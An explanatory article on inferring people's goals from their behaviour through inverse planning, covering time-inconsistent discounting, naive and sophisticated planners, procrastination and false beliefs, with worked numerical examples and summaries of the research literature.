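# Inferring people's goals with explicit models of time inconsistency, false beliefs and limited planning

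## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and why random error is not enough

Inverse planning is a method for inferring people's goals from their actions. An observer, either a person or an algorithm, watches someone (the demonstrator) act, estimates how likely a planner with each candidate goal would be to act that way, and ranks the goals accordingly. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people read each other's intentions. Machine learning researchers use a close relative, inverse reinforcement learning, to give machines goals that are hard to write down.

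To infer goals from behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how goals lead to behaviour. Most work assumes that people choose well apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as giving in to temptation, acting on false beliefs and stopping planning too soon. An observer who treats these errors as random may misjudge what people want. One line of research therefore includes particular failings in the behavioural model and infers them together with the goal.

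### A walk to lunch as a decision problem

Suppose a woman leaves her office for lunch and stops at a corner. A bakery is one block to the left and a salad bar is three blocks to the right. Modellers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. *States* are the situations she can be in, here her position on the street. *Actions* are the moves she can make in each state. *Transitions* specify where each action leads. They are certain in this example, but they can also be uncertain. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of golf, where the player picks a club and a shot but can only estimate where the ball will land. The *reward function* represents her goal by assigning each state or action a number for how much she values it. Here, each block she walks has a reward of −1, and each lunch has some positive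 reward.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning means getting from the four parts to a policy. For each action the planner adds the immediate reward to the reward it can expect afterwards, and the sum is the action's expected utility. With U for the reward function, s and a for the present state and action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′)

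The average depends on what the planner assumes about its own later choices, which becomes important with people who cannot keep to a plan.

### From the behaviour back to the goal

The observer at the corner does not know the reward function. Say there are two candidates. If the woman wants salad, a salad is worth 5 to her and a pastry 2; if she wants a pastry, the values are the other way round. Bayes' rule tells the observer how to weigh the two after seeing her move:

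P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a planner with that goal would act as she did. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1, gives the posterior. The environment affects the likelihood, because a planner's actions depend on where the walls and shops are.

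To fill in the likelihood the observer needs a behavioural model. A perfect planner will not do, because a single step in the wrong direction would then rule a goal out for good. The usual choice is the noisy-rational rule, also called Boltzmann or softmax:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the number α sets how strongly. At α = 0 the demonstrator picks at random; as α grows without limit she always picks the best action. For the woman at the corner, with α = 1, the rule gives these figures:

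| If she wants | Utility of the bakery | Utility of the salad bar | Chance she turns left | Chance she turns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salad | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| a pastry | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

With even prior odds, if she turns right, the posterior for salad is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.007), or about 0.99. If she turns left, the posterior for a pastry is only about 0.79, because someone who mildly prefers salad might well settle for the shop next door. Walking past a near lunch to reach a far one is therefore much stronger evidence than taking the near one. The observer needs no special rule about effort to get this result, because walking already lowers utility in the model. If her choices are noisier, with α = 0.2, the same right turn raises the posterior for salad to only 0.67, because an erratic walker's steps carry less information.

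### Where the method comes from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to infer a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to use reward functions in models of human and animal learning, and to give machines the right reward function so they could act successfully in the same domain. Machines could also copy the policy directly, but a reward function is often a far shorter description. It also remains useful when the new agent's problem differs slightly from the old one, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018).

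Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Ramachandran and Amir later used Bayesian inference to combine a prior with the expert's actions, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions, so the observer need not commit to one.

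Baker and colleagues came to the same computation from psychology. Vision scientists often describe seeing as inverse graphics, working back from an image to the scene that produced it, and Baker and colleagues similarly described understanding action as inverse planning. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated at set points how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some mazes. When the dot went round the wall even though the gap offered a short cut to B, participants rated B less likely. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same steps. The ratings thus depended, as the likelihood does, on what a dot heading for B would have done.

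The experiment also gives an early sign of what happens when a model can explain detours only as random error. The simplest planner tested works this way and gives the dot one fixed goal, while a richer planner lets the goal change on the way. The fixed-goal planner's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and the goal-changing planner's at 0.97. The best-fitting noise parameter, where higher values mean less noise, was 0.5 for the fixed-goal planner and 2.0 for the goal-changing one, so part of what had looked like noise was structure that the simpler planner lacked. In a second experiment, where people saw the whole path and judged the dot's goal at an earlier point, the correlations were further apart, at 0.57 and 0.95.

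Even a crude heuristic based only on the dot's latest step reached a correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment, since all the models made similar predictions on most trials. The correlations also measure only agreement with human judges, as an animated dot has no real goal to check the answers against.

Authors sometimes use "inverse reinforcement learning" and "Bayesian inverse planning" interchangeably. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes them by how they treat the planner. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner that may be limited, and inverts that planner. Under this definition, the unknowns can include how the planner works. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*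 (2026) infers only the parameters that govern how a person with limited resources plans.

### The smoker who wants to quit

The noisy-rational model assumes that people work out the value of every option correctly and err only by sometimes picking a worse one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects to it as a description of limited human reasoning, because someone who followed it exactly would need perfect estimates of value.

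Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Such a person is easy to predict. The trouble lies in what the observer concludes about his values, and a small calculation makes it plain. Let him smoke on nine days out of ten, and write D for the utility of smoking minus the utility of abstaining. With two options the noisy-rational rule reduces to

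P(smokes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × D))

A probability of 0.9 requires α × D = 2.2, so with α = 1 the observer concludes that smoking is worth 2.2 more to the smoker than abstaining. The model correctly predicts a cigarette tomorrow with probability 0.9, but it gets his values backwards, and watching him for another year would only make the observer more confident in this error. Assuming that his choices are more random does not help. At α = 0.5 the inferred difference doubles to 4.4, and D stays positive at any positive α, because under this rule the worse of two options never has more than an even chance of being chosen.

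Economists have relied on the same reasoning to measure value. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, lists softmax among a family of models, including Luce's from 1959, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on its difference in value from the alternatives. That dependence is why Mosteller and Nogee, in their gambling experiments, could treat two lotteries as equally valued when a person chose each half the time. This method works when errors scatter in both directions, but the smoker's errors all go in the same direction.

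Accurate prediction therefore doesn't prove that the observer has found the goal. The noise-only model could be good enough for a tobacco wholesaler who only needs to predict sales, but an assistant that relied on it to help the man would offer him cigarettes.

The noisy-rational rule is still the standard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the usual model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers usually fix the noise parameter at one value for all the feedback, the paper notes, and it proposes adjusting the parameter so that less faithful judgements count for less. This can limit the damage from a biased judgement, but as long as the parameter stays positive, it cannot turn evidence that someone wants to smoke into evidence that they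 want to quit.

The distinction between random and systematic error is less sharp than the smoker example suggests. *Noise and Bias*, a seminar abstract of March 2026, cites recent work in which apparent biases might come from regularities in the noise itself. In its own two experiments, on probability judgements and on people's special preference for sure outcomes in lotteries, neither imprecise valuation nor mental shortcuts alone could explain the choices, so a good behavioural model probably needs both.

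### A catalog of biases

Evans and colleagues keep the noise and add other ways to fail. The result is a bias catalog, a list of systematic departures from optimal behaviour that a modeller writes into the behavioural model by hand. Each entry is an alternative planner with free parameters, and the observer infers which planner is at work, and with what settings, at the same time as the goal. The catalog of Evans and colleagues covers false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing delayed outcomes that makes preferences reverse as the outcomes draw near. It describes a demonstrator by five unknowns:

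θ = (beliefs, U, type of planner, k, α)

Here U is the reward function as before, k is the strength of the discounting and α the noise. The type settles whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Bayes' rule now applies to whole combinations:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The observer finds the probability of a goal by summing the joint posterior over all possible beliefs, planners and noise levels.

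The smoker may like smoking and plan well, or he may prefer to quit but give in whenever a cigarette is at hand. If both explanations give a 0.9 probability that he smokes on any given day, the likelihoods are equal and Bayes' rule leaves the prior odds unchanged, however many days the observer watches. Only behaviour that is more probable under one explanation than the other can change the odds. For example, regularly taking a longer way home that avoids the tobacconist would favour the second explanation, because a contented smoker would have little reason to make the extra effort. Considering both explanations makes the observer uncertain instead of confidently wrong, and more varied evidence is needed to decide between them.

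Even with only a few observed choices, allowing for time inconsistency can reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues consider a demonstrator who eats at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without time inconsistency implies a preference for donuts and can explain the café visit only as noise. When the model allows for time inconsistency, the posterior slightly favours a preference for the café, with probability 0.59, even though the demonstrator chose the donut shop more often.

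Researchers continue to model additional biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) covers biases in what people attend to. Its method assumes the reward function is known, and it reliably recovered these biases from simulated drivers in real traffic scenes. Many other biases could also shape people's decisions, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody has a complete list of them.

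How useful the approach is therefore depends on two things. The first is how well the observer recovers the intended goal (what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, rather than what the behaviour happens to bring about) when the catalog includes the demonstrator's actual failing. The second is how far off the inferred goal is when the catalog lacks that failing, which is called misspecification, and whether the observer can notice. The noisy-rational model is misspecified for the smoker, because its catalog contains only random error and the smoker's failing is of a different kind.

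## People whose preferences reverse over time

A preference reverses over time when a person prefers one option from a distance and another up close, as when a smoker plans to quit tomorrow but then smokes when tomorrow comes. Psychologists and economists trace many such reversals to discounting, which means valuing an outcome less because it lies in the future. Discounting can cause a reversal only when it is steep over the next hour or day and shallow further out, because a near temptation then gains value faster than a distant goal as both approach. This bias always favours the sooner option, so an observer who knows its form can allow for it when inferring the person's goal.

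### Three ways to discount the future

A discount function gives the share of its full value that an outcome keeps when it is d days away. Three forms matter here:

- *Exponential*: δ^d, with δ a little below 1. Each extra day of delay removes the same fraction of the value.
- *Hyperbolic*: 1/(1 + kd). The first day of delay removes the largest fraction, and k sets how steep the curve is.
- *Quasi-hyperbolic*: 1 for an outcome today and β × δ^d for anything later. The factor β, between 0 and 1, represents present bias, a single markdown on everything that is not immediate. At β = 1 the form is exponential again.

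Evans and colleagues illustrate time inconsistency with a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow, followed by the same choice moved 30 days into the future. With some plausible settings, the present values are:

| Discounting | 100 now | 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
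| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 100 | 76 | 51.8 | 56.4 |

The exponential discounter prefers the 100 dollars in both cases. The other two take the 100 dollars today, but prefer the 110 dollars when both sums are a month away. When day 30 comes, they switch to the 100 dollars, although the amounts and dates are the same.

Exponential discounting avoids this reversal because the comparison never depends on the date. The later sum is worth 1.1 × δ times the earlier one, whether the pair lies one day or one year ahead. As Crawford (2012) notes in *Behavioural Economics*, an exponential discounter who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. Only exponential discounting has this property, because if each extra day removes the same fraction of the value, a delay of d days multiplies the value by δ^d, which is the exponential formula. The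 lecture slides *Time Preferences* give the property its usual name, stationarity, and identify it as the assumption that time inconsistency violates.

The two inconsistent forms differ in when the person changes their mind. With k = 1, the hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when the smaller sum is 9 days away and prefers it from then on. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger sum until the day the smaller one becomes available, then switches. Seeing people change their minds a week before the smaller sum is available would therefore be some evidence against the quasi-hyperbolic form.

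### One recursion, two kinds of planner

In the planning formula, an action's value depends partly on what the person expects to do next. Evans and colleagues add discounting to the formula with a counter d, which records how far ahead the person is imagining:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

P(action a in state s at delay d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

People always act at d = 0, so rewards in the present count in full. Each imagined step forward adds 1 to d and shrinks the rewards found there. The formula still needs a rule for the imagined next action a′, and this is the only place where the two kinds of planner differ:

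- The *naive planner* draws a′ from the choice rule at delay d + 1. It assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it weighs them today, from a distance.
- The *sophisticated planner* draws a′ from the choice rule at delay 0. It assumes that its later self will weigh the options as they will look on arrival, when the nearest one counts in full.

Both planners discount the results of the imagined action according to their delay from today. They have the same tastes and impatience, and differ only in their predictions of what they will do later, which the naive planner gets wrong and the sophisticated planner gets right. The distinction comes from economics, where O'Donoghue and Rabin discussed it formally in 1999.

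### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues show the difference on a small street map, adapted here with round numbers. A woman looking for lunch values a doughnut at 5 and a meal at a café at 12. One doughnut shop is 2 steps away on a side road. The main road passes an identical shop after 3 steps and reaches the café after 5. A detour that passes no doughnut shop reaches the café after 6. In this example, k = 1, there is no random noise, and walking carries no penalty except the time it takes.

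From where she stands, the doughnut on the side road is worth 5/3 ≈ 1.67. The café is worth 12/6 = 2 by the main road and 12/7 ≈ 1.71 by the detour.

If she is a naive planner, she sets out for the café along the main road. She expects to walk past the doughnut shop on the way because she judges that choice from the start, at a delay of 3, where the doughnut is worth 5/4 and the café 12/6. One step before the shop, the café is still worth more, at 12/4 against 5/2. At the door, the doughnut is worth its full 5 and the café, two steps further on, only 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. She has walked 3 steps for a doughnut she could have had in 2, which makes no sense as a plan for getting either lunch.

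If she is a sophisticated planner, she imagines the same moment at a delay of 0 and sees that she would stop. The main road would therefore lead her to a doughnut in 3 steps, worth 1.25. Her best remaining options are the side-road doughnut, worth 1.67, and the detour, worth 1.71, so she takes the detour and eats at the café. The extra step only helps her avoid temptation, and economists would class it as a commitment device.

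### Working back from the path to the preference

Suppose the observer has seen only the path and wants to know how much she values the café relative to a doughnut. Each turn she takes limits the answer. A naive planner sets out for the café only if café/6 exceeds doughnut/3, so she must value the café more than twice as much as the doughnut. She stops at the main-road shop only if the doughnut exceeds café/3, so she must value the café less than three times as much. By the same reasoning, a sophisticated planner who takes the detour must value the café between 7/3 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. If the ratio were lower, she would not walk the detour to reach the café, and if it were higher, she could take the main road without stopping at the shop.

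| Café's value as a multiple of the doughnut's | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | side-road shop | side-road shop |
| 2 to 7/3 | starts for the café, stops at the main-road shop | side-road shop |
| 7/3 to 3 | starts for the café, stops at the main-road shop | café by the detour |
| Above 3 | café by the main road | café by the main road |

The naive planner who ends up with a doughnut thus reveals a fairly precise preference for the café. An observer who allows only for random error cannot explain her path well, because she would have gone to the side-road shop if she preferred doughnuts and kept walking if she preferred the café. With the values above and α = 1, a planner who does not discount would stop at the door with a probability of about 0.0009, compared with 0.73 for the naive discounter. When Evans and colleagues ran their full inference on a similar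 path, two explanations remained, very high noise or a naive planner.

In practice the observer does not know k either. A naive planner abandons the trip to the café when the value ratio lies between (1 + 5k)/(1 + 2k) and 1 + 2k. That range is empty unless k is above 1/4, so the path is also evidence about her impatience. At k = 4 the range runs from 7/3 to 9. The observer therefore cannot tell exactly how much she prefers the café, but can tell that she does prefer it, because at every k that fits the path the café is worth at least one and a half times as much as the doughnut. The detour requires a k above 1/2 and a café worth at least twice as much as the doughnut. Evans and colleagues found the same dependence in their posterior for the detour, which favoured combinations in which the café's value and the discount rate were in balance. A low café value could not explain the detour at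 any discount rate.

The upper limit of 1 + 2k grows without bound as k increases, so a sufficiently impatient person could value the café a hundred times as much as a doughnut and still stop at the shop. This supports Evans's claim in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* that ignoring such biases can lead to arbitrarily mistaken inferences, even in simple, uncontrived problems.

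Sophistication can also hide a preference. If the detour is closed, a sophisticated planner who values the café at 2.4 times the doughnut goes straight to the side-road shop, because she knows that on the main road she would end up with a doughnut anyway, only later. She looks like someone who likes doughnuts best. An observer who assumed that she was naive would put the ratio below 2, and one who ignored discounting would miss her preference for the café. Her route reveals that preference only when she has a way, such as the detour, to keep herself from stopping for a doughnut.

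### A task put off for nine days

Procrastination involves the same discounting as temptation, except that the unpleasant part comes first instead of the pleasant part. In a post on inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong model of a person, Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of -1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer knows the utility of working and has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about the task.

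A small calculation shows how someone who cares can behave like this. Let R be 4.8, let it arrive two days after the work, and let k = 1. Seen from any given day, her options are:

| When she does the work | Cost as felt today | Reward as felt today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Tomorrow | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| In two days | −0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| In three days | −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

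Working tomorrow always looks best, because a day's delay halves the felt cost but reduces the felt reward by only a quarter. A naive planner waits each day, expecting to work the next, until the last day, when she works because doing so is worth 0.6 and not working is worth nothing. A sophisticated planner with the same values predicts this pattern. She knows that she will work on day 9 if she hasn't already, so on day 6 she would rather work at once, which is worth 0.6, than wait three days, which is worth 0.55. By the same logic, she works on day 3 rather than wait until day 6, so her foresight shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

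Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two observers, one day at a time. The noisy-rational observer, which must also infer the level of noise, treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care about the task. This inference would be sound if Alice were a good planner, because she would then do the task on the first day if she cared about it and never do it otherwise. After six days of waiting, the observer assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing for her. But Alice does the task on the ninth day. A good planner wouldn't wait eight days and then do it for any value of R, so the observer now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of R jumps back to roughly its starting value.

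The other observer also considers hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. For this observer, a day of waiting is weaker evidence that Alice is indifferent, because a discounter who cared would have waited too, and it never becomes confident that she is. Steinhardt and Evans say the gap between the observers would widen with a longer deadline.

How much this matters in practice depends on when someone acts on the estimate. On day 6 the noisy-rational observer's estimate is firmly wrong, and an assistant that relied on it might drop the paper from her to-do list. By day 9 the estimate is only uninformative. The test also favors the discounting model, because it uses a single simulated sequence of a kind that discounting explains well.

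Real delays have other causes too. Chebolu and Dayan simulate three broad sources of procrastination: exponential discounting, inconsistent discounting and waiting for more interesting tasks. Exponential discounting can lead someone to finish at the last minute without ever changing their mind. Suppose a student receives her grade on a fixed date however early she hands in the essay. Working later then postpones the effort without postponing the reward, so she plans from the start to write it on the last day, and does. Her lateness is no reason to think she values the essay more than she appears to. To tell her apart from Alice, the observer needs either her stated plans or a case where finishing early is better for her, as it is in the simulation because of the small daily penalty.

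### People who partly know themselves

Most people are probably between naive and sophisticated. They know they sometimes give in, but underestimate how often. Economists model this *partial naivety* with two versions of the present-bias factor. The true factor β determines what people do, and the perceived factor β̃ determines what they expect to do later. A sophisticated person has β̃ = β, a fully naive person has β̃ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̃ between β and 1. The catalog of Evans and colleagues omits partial naivety, since each of their time-inconsistent planners is either naive or sophisticated.

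A person's response to a single temptation reveals little about her β̃. Suppose the woman walking to the café discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.3 and δ very close to 1. At the door of the main-road shop she compares 5 with 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and goes in. She foresees this only if 5 also exceeds β̃ × 12, which requires a β̃ below about 0.42. If her β̃ is 0.4, she takes the detour, as a fully sophisticated person would. If it is 0.5, she takes the main road and goes into the shop, as a fully naive person would. Her route therefore lets an observer infer only whether her β̃ is above or below about 0.42.

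Asking people to predict their own behaviour seems an obvious way to learn more, and economists commonly treat those who predict correctly as sophisticated. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, find a flaw in this test. They model a person who remembers what he did but not why, and who never revises his flattering view of his own patience. A student of this kind goes to more parties than he expected. Since he rules out impatience as the cause, he concludes that parties must be more fun than he had thought, and this false belief sends him to still more of them. His belief settles where it fully accounts for his behaviour:

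believed pleasure = true pleasure + (β̃ − β) × harm / (1 − λ)

λ is the weight he puts on his general opinion of parties, as opposed to his impression of the particular one, when he decides whether to go. If β = 0.7, β̃ = 0.9, the harm is 10 and λ = 0.5, he overrates the pleasure by 4. He then goes to as many parties as an accurate person with a present-bias factor of 0.5, and he correctly predicts how many he will attend.

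This matters to an observer trying to separate what he enjoys from how impatient he is. An observer who knew how enjoyable the parties were, and assumed that he knew it too, would estimate β at 0.5, while one who believed what he said about the pleasure would estimate 0.9. Neither gets the true value of 0.7, because his present bias has produced a false belief, and an observer using a catalog that treats the two as unrelated will misread him. A change in circumstances is more revealing, because he still believes that he gives the future a weight of 0.9 and so overestimates how strongly he would respond if, say, the consequences of a hangover at work became worse.

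Heidhues and colleagues argue that experienced payday-loan borrowers fit the description of people who are naive but still predict their own behavior well better than they fit true sophistication. In data from a 2022 study by Allcott and colleagues, the borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives, as the model implies. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has yet tested directly for this kind of naivety.

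### What estimates from real choices show

Outside the laboratory, economists estimate present bias by fitting a full planning model to records of what people did. This is large-scale inverse planning in which the discount factors are among the unknowns. One influential estimate comes from the finances of American households, many of which build up retirement savings while carrying expensive credit-card debt. This pattern is hard to explain with a single discount rate, because the households act patiently about the distant future and impatiently about this month. Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model to it in 2007 and estimated β at about 0.70 and δ at about 0.96 a year. With these values, a household discounts next year's benefits by about a third relative to today's, and each later year's by only another 4 per cent.

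Health decisions have a similar structure, with an unpleasant appointment now and a benefit years later. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied a model with β, β̃ and δ to women's decisions about mammography to measure how much present bias and naivety matter. They argued that almost any data produced by their model would pin down all three factors. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this argument fails. The argument uses a theorem whose conclusion can fail for a negligible set of possible data. When there are more equations than unknowns, as the argument requires, all the data the model can produce fall inside that set, so the theorem's conclusion does not cover them.

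A toy case from their comment shows why counting equations is not enough to establish that the unknowns can be identified. If three measurements each record the sum of the same two numbers, there are three equations and two unknowns, but the two numbers still can't be determined.

The flaw is in the proof, and the model itself may be sound. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, written in 2020), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think that data could in principle determine the factors in Fang and Wang's model. They prove results of this kind for sophisticated people, but their method does not readily extend to partially naive ones. They rely on circumstances that change a person's future prospects but not the present payoff. If such a change shifts the person's choice today, the size of the shift shows how much weight the person gives the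 future.

β and δ are hard to estimate precisely because the weight a person gives the next period is their product, and different pairs can have the same product. The next period counts for 0.672 both when β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96 and when β = 0.8 and δ = 0.84. The weights differ only from two periods ahead, where they are 0.645 and 0.564. In simulations of a three-period problem in which perfect data would reveal both factors, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product precisely but each factor much less precisely. An observer trying to infer goals needs the separate values, because a low δ describes a person who consistently cares little about the future, while a low β describes one who keeps abandoning plans.

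Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking directly for preference reversals, and consider the demand for commitment a promising sign. Someone who locks up her savings when the only benefit is having fewer options later shows that she expects to change her mind. The detour to the café is the same kind of evidence, which is why the observer could infer so much from one extra step. However, fully naive people see no need for commitment, so this evidence would be missing for those whose behaviour departs furthest from their plans.

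### Whether the hyperbola is the right curve

Hyperbolic discounting is still a good summary of the basic pattern, in which people are most impatient about the immediate future, but the evidence does not show that it is the best description. Economists who work with field data mostly use the quasi-hyperbolic form, which has only one more parameter than exponential discounting and allows a simple definition of partial naivety.

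The same curve can also arise in a person who values the future as much as the present. Suppose she judges a future benefit by picturing it, and her picture becomes less reliable the further ahead she looks. If she forecasts sensibly, she gives a less reliable picture less weight and relies more on a general expectation, which we can set at zero. If V is the variance of benefits in general and the error variance of her picture grows by c for each day of delay, she gives her picture of a benefit d days away a weight of V/(V + cd). This equals 1/(1 + kd), with k = c/V, so she behaves like a hyperbolic discounter.

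On this account, k should be lower in situations where people can foresee outcomes more clearly, so it would not be a fixed trait. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, give each person a single k. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic variation in discounting, which casts some doubt on a fixed value.

Under both discount curves, the woman who sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut prefers the café, but the estimates of how much she prefers it do not overlap. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.7 and δ close to 1, her path implies that the café is worth between 1 and 1.43 times as much as the doughnut. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio is at least 1.5 for any k. An observer can thus be fairly confident about which lunch she wanted without knowing the exact form of her impatience, but should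 not put much trust in an estimate of how much more she wanted it.

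## False beliefs about the world and about what actions do

The woman who set out for the café and ended up with a doughnut knew which shops were open and where each road led. She was wrong only about her own future choices. Other people plan well but start from false beliefs, which modellers divide into two kinds. Someone who walks to a closed café thinking it is open has a false belief about the state of the world. A driver who brakes on packed snow as if the road were dry has a false belief about what her action will do, which in a Markov decision process is an error about the transitions between states.

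People can correct some of these errors more easily than others. The walker learns the truth when she reaches the café door, and models of false beliefs let her correct her belief there. The driver may misjudge snow for years, so models of this kind of error usually treat it as fixed. In both cases, the observer can keep the planner from the earlier models and change only the information it uses, but it is hard to tell the person's goal apart from her error.

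### Planning without seeing everything

A *partially observable Markov decision process* describes someone who cannot see the whole state. It adds two parts to the ordinary four: a set of observations, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Since the planner doesn't know the state, she works from a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every state she might be in. When she makes an observation o, Bayes' rule turns her old belief into a new one:

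new belief in s ∝ P(o | s) × old belief in s

If the world may have changed since she last looked, she first moves her belief forward according to the transitions.

Suppose a café four blocks from a woman's office opens nine days out of ten. She can see from her window whether its awning is out. The awning is out on 95 per cent of the days when the café opens and 10 per cent of the days when it is closed, because staff sometimes forget to take it in. If she sees the awning, her belief that the café is open rises from 0.9 to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If she doesn't see it, her belief falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.09), or about 0.33.

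She then chooses an action by its expected utility under the belief. Leaving out the discounting, the formula that Evans and colleagues use is

EU(belief, a) = average over s of [U(s, a) + average of EU(next belief, a′)]

The outer average weights each state by how probable she thinks it is. The inner average is over what she might see next and what she would then do.

Let a meal at the café be worth 10 to her and a pastry from the bakery 4, and let each block cost her 1. The bakery is one block from the office in the opposite direction, so it is five blocks from the café. Going straight there is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If p is her belief that the café is open, walking to the café is worth

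−4 + p × 10 + (1 − p) × (4 − 5) = 11p − 5

because if she finds it closed she will walk back to the bakery. With the awning out this comes to 5.9, so she heads for the café. Without the awning it comes to −1.3, and she buys a pastry.

### A walk to a closed café

One day the café is closed, but the staff have left the awning out overnight. The woman walks four blocks, finds the door locked and walks five blocks back to the bakery. An observer who knows that the café is closed, and assumes that she knows it too, sees her walk nine blocks for a pastry she could have had after one. Liking the café's food cannot explain this, because on this assumption she never expected to get any, so the observer is left with the walk itself as something she might value. The table compares three explanations under the noisy-rational rule with α = 1. It assumes that a person who likes walking gains 0.5 from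 each block.

| Explanation | Value of going straight to the bakery | Value of going to the café first | Chance she goes to the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it is closed and dislikes walking | 3 | −5 | 0.0003 |
| She knows it is closed and likes walking | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| She thinks it is open and dislikes walking | 3 | 5.9 | 0.95 |

Suppose the observer starts with a 1 per cent probability that she likes walking. If the observer considers only the two explanations in which she knows the café is closed, that probability rises to 97 per cent after a single lunch hour. An observer who also allows that she chooses almost at random could attribute her behaviour to random choice instead, which is no closer to the truth. If the observer gives a prior probability of 10 per cent to her falsely believing that the café is open, the posterior probability of that belief is about 90 per cent,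 and the probability that she likes walking is 9 per cent.

The two remaining explanations predict different behavior the next day. If the café stays closed, a woman who had wrongly thought it was open will go straight to the bakery, while one who likes the walk will take the detour again.

If the false-belief explanation is right, the observer also learns something about her taste in food. The trip is worth making only if p × (V + 1) is greater than 8, where V is the café's value to her. V must therefore be above 7 if she was certain the café was open, and above 15 if she gave it an even chance. The more confident she was, the less she needs to have liked the café for the trip to be worth making.

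Evans and colleagues found the same pattern on their street map when they closed a noodle shop that lay along the longer route to the vegetarian café. If the walker strongly believed that the shop was open, the model gave the noodles a high value, because she would have set out for them only if she valued them highly. If she did not believe it was open, the model explained her path equally well whatever value it gave the noodles.

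That result also weakens a conclusion from the previous section. The same long detour around a doughnut shop could be taken by a sophisticated planner avoiding temptation or by a person who wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the route in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Both these people and the model rated false beliefs and plain preferences above the avoidance of temptation. The temptation explanation works only for a narrow range of values, whereas many combinations of wanting noodles and not knowing about the closure would produce the same route. An observer needs to know what the person believed about the places along a detour before interpreting it as self-control.

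### How people attribute beliefs and desires together

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people draw such joint inferences about each other. In their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch at one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has two parking spots for trucks, and from the office he can see only the near one, where the Korean truck is parked. In one animation, he walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and eats Korean food. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appeared in the animation.

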